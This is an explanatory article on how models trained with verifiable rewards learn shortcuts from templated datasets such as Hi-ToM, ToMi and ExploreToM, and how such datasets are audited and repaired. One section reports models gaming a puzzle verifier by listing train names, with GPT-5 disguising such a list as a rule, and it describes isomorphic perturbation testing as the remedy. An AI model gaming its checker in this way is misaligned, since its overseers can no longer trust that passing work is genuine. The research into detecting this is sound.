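| Random draws | Words and choices that fill the slots | Names, objects, who moves what |
| Layout rules | Fixed wording and order of events | Everyone enters together, then leaves one at a time |
| Level | One finished problem | One story with a question |
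| Reward function | Program that computes and checks the answer | A record of what each person has seen |

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks the answers and rewards the correct ones. Unlike PPO, the RLVR algorithms in the experiments below have no critic. They compare each attempt's reward with the average for its group or batch and make the better attempts more likely. The model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers. The program may give extra reward for formatting the reasoning and answer correctly, but it doesn't check whether the reasoning makes sense.

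### Hi-ToM

Hi-ToM tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. It builds on a classic test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. To predict where Sally will look, one has to realize that she still believes the marble is in the basket.

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended this to beliefs about beliefs. A zeroth-order question asks where an object really is, and a first-order question asks where one character thinks it is. A second-order question asks where one character thinks another thinks it is, and so on up to the fourth order, which involves four characters.

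Each story has five characters and one to three chapters. In a chapter, characters enter a room together and see an object in a container. One at a time, they either move the object to another container or leave it alone, then exit. In half of the stories, characters mislead each other afterwards, in public or in private. The program tracks what every character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs, and looks up the answer in that record.

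The program chooses from 40 names, 30 rooms, 37 objects and 39 containers. Choosing five names in order, one room and one object already gives about 88 billion combinations. But a one-chapter story without lies has only 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible patterns of who moves the object.

He and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts. In two older tests, the correct answer was always one of the last two containers in the story or one of the only two. In Hi-ToM, each quarter of the story contains between 19% and 29% of the correct answers. The program also inserts irrelevant sentences, such as a remark that a character likes some container, to make the stories less predictable. Each question has 15 answer choices, so a random guess is right about 6.7% of the time. These measures vary where the answer appears in the text, but the answer still depends in the same way on the order in which the characters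 leave.

### One rule for 95% of the questions

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Hi-ToM. It answered more than 95% of third- and fourth-order questions correctly but, oddly, only 89.5% of first- and second-order ones, and its written reasoning was incoherent. They checked the questions by hand and found a rule that explained these results. Choosing the object's location when the "outermost agent" left the scene gives the right answer to 95% of all questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones.

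Zhong and colleagues don't define "outermost agent". An invented story shows why the definition matters. Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev enter a kitchen and see a lemon in a red box. Ana moves it to a blue jar and leaves. Ben then moves it to a green bag and leaves. Carla moves it to a white drawer and leaves, and Dev moves it to a black tin and leaves.

| Question | Correct answer | Where the lemon was when the first-named character left | When the last-named character left | When the earliest of the three left |
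| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where does Carla think Dev thinks Ben thinks the lemon is? | Green bag | White drawer | Green bag | Green bag |
| Where does Ben think Dev thinks Carla thinks the lemon is? | Green bag | Green bag | White drawer | Green bag |

In the first question, Carla and Dev both watched Ben leave while the lemon was in the green bag, and each knows the other saw it. In the second, Ben doesn't know about the later moves, so he assumes everyone still thinks the lemon is in the green bag.

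The reported accuracy doesn't fit the most natural reading of "outermost", which is the first-named character, whose thoughts contain everyone else's. Suppose five characters each move the object with probability one half, always to an unused container, and the question names some of them in random order. The object's location when the first-named character leaves is then the right answer to 65% of second-order questions, 51% of third-order ones and 43% of fourth-order ones. By symmetry, the figures are the same for the last-named character. The location when whichever named character leaves earliest does so is always right.

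Two published examples also point to the earliest leaver. In one, which He and colleagues list as a typical mistake, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered a third-order question with the place where the first-named character had last seen the object. The other is a three-chapter story in Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* The question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the object is. The correct answer is where it was when Chloe left in the first chapter, the only chapter in which all four were in the room together. Chloe was the first of them to leave. The object was somewhere else when Oliver last left the room.

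The rule therefore most likely refers to whichever named character leaves first. The lies are probably the main reason it sometimes fails. A private lie changes what the listener believes and what the speaker thinks the listener believes, but it shouldn't affect most of the more deeply nested beliefs. This fits the reported figures, which imply the rule is right for about 91% or 92% of lower-order questions, depending on whether the total includes zeroth-order ones.

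In stories without lies, the rule follows from how the chapters work, because everyone sees everything until they leave, and nobody looks back in. It is a lot like the rule "go north if open, otherwise east" in the binary tree maze. The Hi-ToM rule reduces a question about four nested beliefs to a search for one event.

A small change to the kitchen story breaks the rule. Suppose Ben looks through the window after leaving and sees Carla move the lemon, and neither she nor Dev notices him. Ben now thinks that Dev thinks that Carla thinks the lemon is in the white drawer, but the rule still gives the green bag.

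### What models learn from Hi-ToM

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used RLVR to train separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, on different orders of Hi-ToM question, each with 900 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last row is a calculation, explained below.

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
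| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Second order only | 41.7 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| Rule that ignores the question | 39 | 61 | 78 | 90 |

The untrained model did best on first-order questions, as expected. After training on only the first three orders, it did best on fourth-order questions. Sarangi and Salam doubt that the model mastered nested beliefs. They think it exploited patterns in the templates that become more predictive at higher orders.

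A simple calculation supports this. Consider a rule that ignores the question and always answers with the object's location when the first character leaves. A question that names more characters is more likely to include that one. In the one-chapter setup above, the rule's accuracy on questions of order $k$ is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{6-k} \frac{\binom{5-m}{k-1}}{\binom{5}{k}}\, 2^{-(m-1)}.$$

Here $m$ is the position in the leaving order of the named character who leaves earliest. The fraction is the probability of each value of $m$, and $2^{-(m-1)}$ is the probability that nobody moved the object between the first exit and that character's exit. The rule's accuracy rises from 39% on first-order questions to 90% on fourth-order ones.

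The accuracy of the model trained only on fourth-order questions is within nine percentage points of this rule's at every order, so the model may have largely stopped using the names in the question. The match isn't proof, because the calculation leaves out the lies and multiple chapters that real Hi-ToM stories can have. The model trained on three orders must use the names to some extent, since it scored 73.3% on first-order questions. But if it sometimes failed to find the right character and used the first one to leave instead, its accuracy would still rise with the order.

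The improvement did not carry over to OpenToM, a test whose stories come from a language model rather than fixed templates. The model trained on three orders of Hi-ToM scored 59.9% there, up from 59.2% before training. None of the seven combinations of training data that Sarangi and Salam tried made a significant difference on OpenToM.

The training could fail to carry over even to a new question format. FANToM is a set of conversations that characters join and leave. Training on its questions about false beliefs raised accuracy on them from 27.0% to 91.5%. But when asked to list the characters who knew a particular fact in the same kind of conversation, the trained model scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

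In a revised version, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), Sarangi and Salam report that scores on unfamiliar tests did sometimes improve, but at unpredictable points in training, and that a gain on one test did not extend to others.

Lu and colleagues trained even smaller models on a mixture of Hi-ToM-style and other questions. A half-billion-parameter model went from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions, despite training only on lower orders. A 1.5-billion-parameter model roughly doubled its Hi-ToM accuracy while its responses became 88% shorter. It often just repeated the answer or copied parts of the prompt in place of reasoning.

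They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct answers. These models received no examples of reasoning, yet most did about as well as those trained with RLVR. This suggests that a model can do well on Hi-ToM without working through the characters' beliefs step by step in writing, though it may still track them internally.

Their models also improved on ToMi, a test they had not trained on, with a 7-billion-parameter model going from 54.7% to 74.0%. This gain may not show transfer, because ToMi also consists of program-written stories about people moving objects between containers. Zhong and colleagues found that two simple rules, which name the first or last container depending on the wording of the question, correctly answer 75% of it.

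### Training that lowers scores elsewhere

A shortcut learned from one dataset can also make a model worse at another. Zhong and colleagues trained models on ExploreToM, whose generator searches for stories that are difficult for language models. This dataset also has shortcuts. For questions about a room, the answer is nearly always the only room in the story or the one mentioned most prominently. For questions about a container, the last one mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together, the two rules correctly answer 87% of the questions.

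The table shows how training on ExploreToM affected the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training on ExploreToM | Accuracy on ExploreToM (%) | Accuracy on Hi-ToM (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| RLVR with written reasoning | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| RLVR with the answer only | 96.1 | 34.0 |

The drop on Hi-ToM is about the same for all three methods, so the data are a more likely cause than the training algorithm. Sarangi and Salam saw a similar drop, from 44.4% to 37.1%, when they trained the same base model on ExploreToM with a different RLVR algorithm.

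Neither experiment shows that the models had learned those two rules. But a habit of naming the last container would lower a model's score on Hi-ToM, where most questions ask about characters who left before the last move. The written reasoning also got worse, with other language models rating its logical consistency at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 after.

### Training that transferred

Zhong and colleagues also trained models on datasets that had passed their check for shortcuts. In one experiment, they trained only on first-order OpenToM questions. Accuracy on second-order questions rose from 45.7% to 74.3% with RLVR and written reasoning, and to 65.3% with supervised fine-tuning. The RLVR model still did better on first-order questions, at 95%.

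Training on all of OpenToM and testing on other datasets gave positive but less clear results. RLVR raised accuracy on ToMATO, a set of conversations, from 67.5% to 70.4%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 56.8%. RLVR also raised accuracy on ExploreToM from 62.0% to 71.0%, but a shortcut could account for some of that gain.

Sarangi and Salam started from the same model, so its size alone can't explain why their training failed to transfer. Unlike Hi-ToM, OpenToM has no known shortcuts, but its stories are also more varied, and some of its questions are about attitudes instead of locations. Zhong and colleagues also couldn't test questions above the second order, because every dataset they knew of with such questions had severe shortcuts.

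The best evidence that templates can teach something general comes from another kind of task. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10,000 problems from each of four rule-based generators. One creates a small world of fictional people, produces an encyclopedia-style article about each, and generates questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The other three produce arithmetic word problems, family trees, and puzzles about liars and truth-tellers.

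They then tested the models on five sets of real-world questions, mostly based on Wikipedia, that require combining several facts. The models received the relevant text along with distracting paragraphs. Training on any of the four generators improved performance on all five sets. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained between 56% and 131% relative to its original scores when trained on the fictional people. Because those people are fictional, the model can't have learned useful facts about the real world from them.

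Part of such a gain could come from learning to write answers in the expected format. To check this, Kabra and colleagues trained models with a reward for the format alone. The table gives scores on HotpotQA, one of the real-world sets, where a score of 1 means a perfect match with the correct answers.

| Training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.36 | 0.59 |
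| Reward for format only | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked arithmetic solutions | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| RLVR on arithmetic word problems | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Format explains little of the smaller model's gain from RLVR. It could explain more than half of the larger model's gain, although the differences are small compared with the standard error of about 0.02 for each score. Kabra and colleagues also found that, although only the final answer earned reward, correct intermediate answers appeared more often in the models' reasoning as training went on, which better formatting would not produce.

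These tasks may transfer better because the answer depends on every step. To find the birdwatcher's friend's nephew, a model has to identify the birdwatcher, then the friend, then the nephew, and a mistake at any step usually leads to the wrong person. In Hi-ToM, by contrast, adding another character to the question often makes the answer easier to guess. This explanation is plausible but untested, and *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* describes the conditions for robust generalization as underexplored. Training on real questions of the same kind still worked better than training on the generated ones.

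### Larger and newer models

None of these four groups trained a model with more than 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Within that range, the results don't show a clear trend with model size. In the ExploreToM experiment, models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters learned about equally well, and both got worse at Hi-ToM. But Lu and colleagues found that 7-billion-parameter models kept writing meaningful reasoning after RLVR, while smaller models mostly stopped.

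A much stronger model might be less likely to learn the Hi-ToM rule. If every attempt at a problem is correct, all the attempts earn the same reward, and an algorithm that compares each reward with the group's average does not update the model. Training would therefore put little pressure on a model that already tracks beliefs reliably to switch to a shortcut. This follows from how the algorithm works, but these experiments did not test it.

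The rule also matters when researchers use Hi-ToM only as a test, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) still did in October 2026. A high score is better evidence of reasoning if the model never trained on Hi-ToM, but a capable model could still detect the rule without that training.

### How far the parallel with CoinRun goes

In both CoinRun and Hi-ToM, the reward is correct and the problem comes from the generator. Testing on new examples from the same generator doesn't reveal it. A model that follows the Hi-ToM rule gets only 5% of questions wrong, and only 1% of third- and fourth-order questions. Tracking beliefs therefore earns slightly more reward in training than following the rule, whereas a CoinRun agent gains nothing from looking for the coin.

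The term goal misgeneralization fits CoinRun better than Hi-ToM, because the Hi-ToM rule is only a different way to answer the same question. When the rule fails, the model gives a wrong answer, as it would if it couldn't reason about beliefs at all. This is closer to what Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability.

Language models also start with some knowledge of the task. A CoinRun agent begins with random weights and gets no instructions, so it must infer the goal from reward alone. A language model can read the question, and the Qwen model already answered most first-order questions correctly before RLVR. RLVR can build on this ability, which may be why some training transferred. It can also damage the ability, as training on fourth-order questions alone did.

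The other big difference is that people can read a language model's reasoning. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a trained model writes that Jack was still in the room when the beans went into a red envelope, so he thinks they are there. It then concludes that Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are there, without addressing what Nathan or Emma saw. Hilton and colleagues had to analyse the internal activity of a CoinRun agent's network to learn anything comparable.

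But this only helps if the model writes its reasoning down, and some of the smaller models stopped doing so. Even written reasoning may not determine the answer. Zhong and colleagues found that about 15% of the mistakes made by models trained on shortcut-free data came from choosing the wrong option after logically correct reasoning.

Lu and colleagues tested whether written reasoning contains useful information by giving it to another model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 30.5% of fourth-order questions correctly by itself. It answered 91.8% correctly when given the reasoning of a trained 7-billion-parameter model, and 77.3% when they removed the conclusion from that reasoning. The reasoning helps the model find the answer, but a note of which character left first and where the object was at the time would help too.

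## How are templated tasks audited and repaired?

Zhong and colleagues found the rule that answers 95% of Hi-ToM's questions only because a trained model's scores looked odd. They then built a procedure to search for such rules directly, and four of the eight theory-of-mind datasets they tested failed. A designer can often change the generator to remove a known shortcut, but it is much harder to show that no others remain.

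### Searching for rules that work too well

In the first part of the audit, a language model receives a small sample of questions with their answers, spread evenly over question types and answers. It lists possible shortcuts, which are rules that might work without any reasoning about beliefs, such as "choose the container mentioned last". The auditors turn each rule into a short program and score it on a separate set of questions.

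They compare the rule's accuracy $A$ with a baseline. If each question has $K$ answer options, the baseline is

$$A_0 = \max\left(\frac{1}{K},\, A_{\text{majority}}\right),$$

where $A_{\text{majority}}$ is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A dataset fails if any rule has $A - A_0 \ge 0.2$ and a binomial test gives a p-value below 0.05. The auditors run the whole search three times.

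In ToMi, two simple rules answer 75% of the questions correctly. The object is always in one of two containers, so a guess between them is right half the time. If no single answer is right more often than that, $A - A_0 = 0.75 - 0.50 = 0.25$, and ToMi fails. The number of test questions also matters. With 20 questions, the rules would get 15 right, and guessing would do at least that well only 2% of the time. With 12 questions, the rules would get 9 right, but guessing would do at least that well 7% of the time, so the result would not count.

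A rule can pass this test without being a shortcut. One of the ToMi rules is to answer with the final container when the question contains "really" or "now", and the other is to answer with the first container when the question is about the beginning. Those questions are about where the object is or was, not what anyone believes, so the rules are the right way to answer them. An auditor should score each type of question separately.

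The second part of the audit looks for surface clues, such as an answer option's length or how many words it shares with the story. For each feature $Z$, the auditors calculate its mutual information with the correctness label $Y$ and divide by the entropy of $Y$:

$$\frac{I(Z;Y)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid Z)}{H(Y)}.$$

Entropy measures uncertainty, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once the feature is known. The result is 0 if the feature gives no information about the correct answer and 1 if it fully determines it. A dataset fails if the average over all features is at least 0.15. For a yes/no question with balanced answers, a feature that predicts the right answer 75% of the time scores 0.19, and one that predicts it 70% of the time scores 0.12.

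Averaging can hide a strong clue. If one of seven features reveals the answer and the other six are useless, the average is only 0.14. The search for rules would probably find a clue that strong, but it misses any rule that applies to only a tenth of the questions. Even if such a rule is always right, it can raise overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, which is below the threshold.

Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM failed the audit. On each, the best rules scored over 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4o did without extra training. Some FANToM questions offer two options, and if one contains the phrase "does not provide", the other is always correct. OpenToM, ToMATO and two datasets that include video passed. Questions that only require keeping track of events were more vulnerable than questions about people's intentions.

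Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered shortcuts may remain, and ran a further test on two of the datasets that passed the audit. They had GPT-5 make small changes that reverse the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". A model that relies on the rest of the story would keep giving the old answer. On OpenToM, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 66.0% for a model trained with supervised fine-tuning, and from 89.1% to 81.2% for one trained with RLVR. Most of the RLVR model's remaining errors came from rewrites that left the right answer unclear. The fine-tuned model's larger drop suggests that a model can learn to rely on the wrong clues from a dataset that passes the audit.

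### Changing the surface and keeping the logic

A tester can also change details that shouldn't matter and see whether a model still gets the answer right. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues did this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) with 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. They replaced the names and numbers with variables, added conditions to keep the answers sensible (for example, that one number must divide another), and generated 50 versions of each problem.

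Of the 25 models Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. In a separate test, adding one irrelevant clause lowered scores by up to 65%. The researchers hypothesized that language models could not really reason and were imitating solutions from their training data.

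Later work has weakened that conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all small by current standards, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. They also found that the test's generator had introduced a regularity: its templates tended to produce larger numbers than the original problems contain, which made the arithmetic harder. After they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

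More capable models lose less accuracy when the problems are altered. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 model configurations on the GSM-Symbolic problems. They also had language models rewrite the story around a problem while keeping its numbers and answer. The table gives the change in accuracy from the original problems, in percentage points.

| Model | New names and numbers | New story | Both |
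| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.9 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | −1.3 | −2.6 | −7.6 |
| o3 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −8.7 |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | −5.2 | −4.5 | −11.8 |
| Average of all 14 | −2.4 | −4.0 | −8.3 |

The drops for new stories are probably overstated. Singh and colleagues filtered out many of the rewrites on which three other models all agreed, because these were likely to be easy, so the remaining problems are harder than a random selection. Irrelevant information causes less trouble than it did in 2024. On the same 100 problems, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when given distracting context.

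All 50 versions of a GSM-Symbolic problem have the same solution steps, so a model could solve every problem by learning one procedure for each of the 100 templates. The test can detect memorization of particular wording or answers, but not reliance on the templates.

### Renaming objects and checking the answer again

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), renaming exposed a different kind of shortcut. Each puzzle describes several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A program then checks whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle.

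Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes the check without explaining what makes them eastbound. GPT-5 once made such a list look like a rule by calling a train eastbound if it had any of several named cars.

Isomorphic perturbation testing catches both tricks:

1. The model answers the puzzle once, and the program checks the answer as usual.
2. The program gives every train and car a new name but leaves colours and other properties alone.
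3. It checks the same answer against the renamed puzzle.

Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. A rule about red cars passes both checks, but a list of names fails the second because the names no longer exist.

They ran GPT-5-mini on 1,000 puzzles at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Shortcuts | Hardest puzzles solved with a genuine rule |
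| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0 | 8% |
| Medium | 32 | 23% |
| High | 84 | 44% |

More reasoning produced more shortcuts, but it also produced many more genuine solutions. GPT-5 took four shortcuts, while the smaller GPT-5-nano took 368. Models that, as far as Helff and colleagues could tell, had not been trained with RLVR took none. Two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR also took none, so RLVR doesn't always lead to this behaviour.

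To test whether the reward caused the shortcuts, they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in which check determined the reward. After about 250 training steps with the ordinary check, the model's reward began to diverge from what the renamed check would have given. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the weak check caused the shortcuts, although it comes from one small model and one type of puzzle.

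The weakness is in the answer checker, not the puzzle generator. The checker rewards answers the designer doesn't want, so this is a case of specification gaming, and a better checker fixes it.

Renaming can still help to find regularities in templates. Suppose a generator always numbers the eastbound trains first, and a model has to predict which way a train is going. The model could use the number and ignore the cars. If it does, its accuracy will fall when the tester shuffles the numbers. But renaming only reveals clues in the names. It would not reveal the Hi-ToM rule, which depends on where the object was when the "outermost agent" left the scene and works equally well whatever the characters are called.

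### Balanced answers and matched pairs

The simplest repair is to make all answers equally common, so that always giving the same answer does no better than chance. But problems can still contain clues that vary with the answer. A stronger repair is to generate pairs of almost identical problems with opposite answers.

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) did this for satisfiability problems. Each problem is a list of clauses, such as "$x$ or not $y$", and is solvable if some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Adding a clause can make a solvable problem unsolvable, but never the reverse, so a network could do well on a carelessly generated dataset by counting clauses.

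Their generator adds random clauses until the problem becomes unsolvable. It then copies the problem and reverses one item in the copy's last clause, changing $x$ to "not $x$" or the other way round. For example, only $x = y = \text{true}$ satisfies the clauses "$x$ or $y$", "not $x$ or $y$" and "$x$ or not $y$". Adding "not $x$ or not $y$" makes the problem unsolvable. Reversing the first item of that clause in the copy gives "$x$ or not $y$", so the copy is solvable.

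Negating one literal in the last clause always makes the problem solvable again. Because adding that clause made the problem unsolvable, any values that satisfy the earlier clauses must make all of its literals false. Negating one of those literals makes it true, so the same values then satisfy every clause.

Both problems in a pair have the same numbers of clauses and variables and the same clause lengths. A rule that uses only these properties, even in combination, gives the same answer to both, so it is right exactly half the time.

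The pairs average about 200 clauses and 1,000 items. A standard recurrent network did no better than 50%, even on the problems it trained on. NeuroSAT, a network that Selsam and colleagues designed for this task, reached 85%. For 70% of the solvable problems, they could also read a solution from NeuroSAT's internal activity, which is good evidence that it was searching for one. NeuroSAT also solved 85% of 4,888 solvable graph problems, a kind it had never trained on.

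Pairing removes the clues that the two problems in a pair share, but a second experiment shows that the difference between them can become a clue. In this experiment, every unsolvable problem contained one of three small contradictions, and its partner contained the same clauses with one item reversed. The network reached 100% accuracy, apparently by learning to recognize the three contradictions. Selsam and colleagues saw no evidence that it had learned a general method.

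Repairing Hi-ToM would raise the same difficulty. Each story could be paired with a version in which someone looks back through the window, as Ben does in the changed kitchen story. But if looking back always changed the answer, a model could learn to react to the word "window". Some characters would therefore have to look back before anything had moved, so that the answer stayed the same.

### What ToMi's generator leaves fixed

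ToMi was itself an attempt to make stories less predictable. Its generator, described in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* by Le, Boureau and Nickel, randomizes who enters first and whether a character leaves before or after the object moves. It may also add a third character who enters and leaves, and up to two irrelevant sentences stating that someone likes or hates something. The program keeps generating stories until it has equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories.

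Their pseudo-code also shows that the object always starts in one container and moves exactly once, to a second one. As a result, there are only two plausible answers to any question about where someone thinks the object is.

Balancing the types of story doesn't balance these answers. In the pseudo-code, Anne moves the object to the second container, so she always knows it is there. Sally, the other character, knows this in the true-belief stories. If "second-order false belief" means that Sally has found out but Anne doesn't realize it, Sally knows it in those stories too. "The second container" is then the right answer to all questions about what Anne thinks and two thirds of those about what Sally thinks. If both kinds of question are equally common, a model that always gives this answer gets 83% of them right. The designer could fix this by balancing the answers within each type of question,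 or by letting the object move back.

### Many generators at once

Researchers can train a model on many generators instead of perfecting one. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 generators with matching answer checkers, in subjects such as algebra, logic and games. *RLVE* (2025) describes a similar system with a difficulty setting $d$ that controls how much reasoning a problem should take. In a sorting task, for instance, a higher $d$ means a longer list. *TRON* (2026) extends the approach to images, with 520 environments.

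Training on hundreds of generators should favour more general skills, because a shortcut for one is unlikely to work for the others. But each template has its own wording, so a model can easily identify which generator a problem came from and could learn a separate shortcut for each. A fairer test uses only generators that were left out of training.

Another warning sign is a model that does just as well, or better, when the difficulty setting $d$ increases, because the extra steps may not matter. Models trained on Hi-ToM, for example, scored higher on questions about more deeply nested beliefs.

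### Environments written by language models

Language models can now write the generators too. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOENV*, had coding agents turn short themes into complete game environments, including a level generator and a program that checks whether levels are valid. The average cost was $4.12. Of 100 environments, 65 passed three checks:

- A simple agent can play the game without crashing it.
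- The generator reliably produces valid levels, for instance ones with a reachable goal.
- A weaker language model does not consistently earn more reward than a stronger one.

None of these checks looks for shortcuts. If a game always put the goal in the same corner, it could pass all three. The third check might even favour such a game, since a stronger model may detect the pattern sooner.

Eight of the 36 environments that the team selected for its final dataset do block one kind of shortcut. In these, words mean the opposite of what a player would expect, so poison might restore health. A model can't rely on what it already knows and has to learn what poison does by playing.

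*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model both to write environments and to solve them. The model also writes a hint for each environment. Its reward for writing the environment is its performance with the hint minus its performance without it, which serves as an estimate of regret. This should discourage environments that the model can already solve by a shortcut, since the hint adds little there, but not environments that would teach it new shortcuts.

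The same paper illustrates the format of these environments with a short program for a word-guessing game. The player has six attempts, but the list of possible answers contains only four words. An agent that learned the list could win every time by trying the words in order, without using the feedback on its guesses. The example is deliberately minimal, but a language model could write an environment with the same flaw.

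Liu and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model scored an average of 5.3 points higher on eight outside tests than the best alternative trained on fixed environments, so it had learned something that carries over to other tasks. Basing the environments on documents from a large text collection and giving the designer a memory of earlier environments both proved critical. This fits the concern that a model without such guidance would keep writing similar environments, but we can't tell from benchmark scores which regularities the environments contain.

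### Can every clue be removed?

Some clues come from the task itself, not from the designer's choices. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows this with simple logic problems. Each problem lists facts and rules, such as "Alice is kind" and "if kind, then happy", and asks whether a statement like "Alice is happy" follows. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never makes a provable statement unprovable, so statements tend to be true more often in problems with more rules.

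The number of rules in a problem can be a strong clue to whether the statement is true. In one dataset, the statement was true in 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80 rules.

"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to answer logic problems directly with true or false. The paper proved that some setting of BERT's weights solves every problem in the set. One version of the generator chose the facts and rules first and then worked out the answer. The other chose the answers first and then added facts and rules to match. After training on the first kind of problem, BERT correctly answered 95.5% of the hardest problems of that kind but only 57.3% of the hardest of the second kind. After training on both kinds, its accuracy still fell to 55.2% on the hardest problems from a slightly modified version of the second generator.

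To remove the clue, examples were discarded until true and false answers were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. This raised BERT's accuracy on the hardest problems of the second kind from 57.3% to 68.1%.

But this method becomes expensive when there are several clues. Suppose that a share $p$ of the problems with some combination of properties are true. To get a balanced set of the original size, the generator has to produce

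$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many problems, because the rarer answer must make up half of the final set.

| Properties of the problem | Share that are true | Problems needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| Also an average rule length of about 2.7 | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| Also 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times as many |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is infeasible to find all such clues and remove them together. Their conclusion is convincing for randomly generated problems, but they exempt data that someone has "adversarially constructed", which includes matched pairs. The number of clauses in a satisfiability problem is the same sort of clue as the number of rules here. Using matched pairs, Selsam and colleagues removed that clue, along with every other property that the two problems in a pair share, without discarding anything.

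Pairing can't remove every clue either, as the planted contradictions showed. In a sense, no method could, because the text of a problem determines its answer. Some calculation on the text will therefore always predict the answer perfectly. A designer can only try to ensure that no calculation much easier than the intended reasoning predicts it well.

The argument is also weaker for questions with many possible answers. A large number of rules suggests "true", but it doesn't help identify which of 40 people is someone's nephew. Having more answer options doesn't rule out a shortcut, though, since Hi-ToM offers 15 and still has one.

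The clues are in the data, so they exist whichever model trains on it. Experiments with BERT can't show whether a modern model that writes out its reasoning would come to rely on them. Such reliance can develop on other generated tasks. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* reports that RLVR improved scores on two kinds of mathematical problem, often by reinforcing superficial heuristics instead of teaching new ways to reason.

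A tester can discover that a model depends on a clue without knowing what the clue is. Zhang and colleagues exposed such a dependence by generating the same kind of question in a different order, starting with the answers. Many templated tasks would allow a similar test, but it requires writing a second generator.
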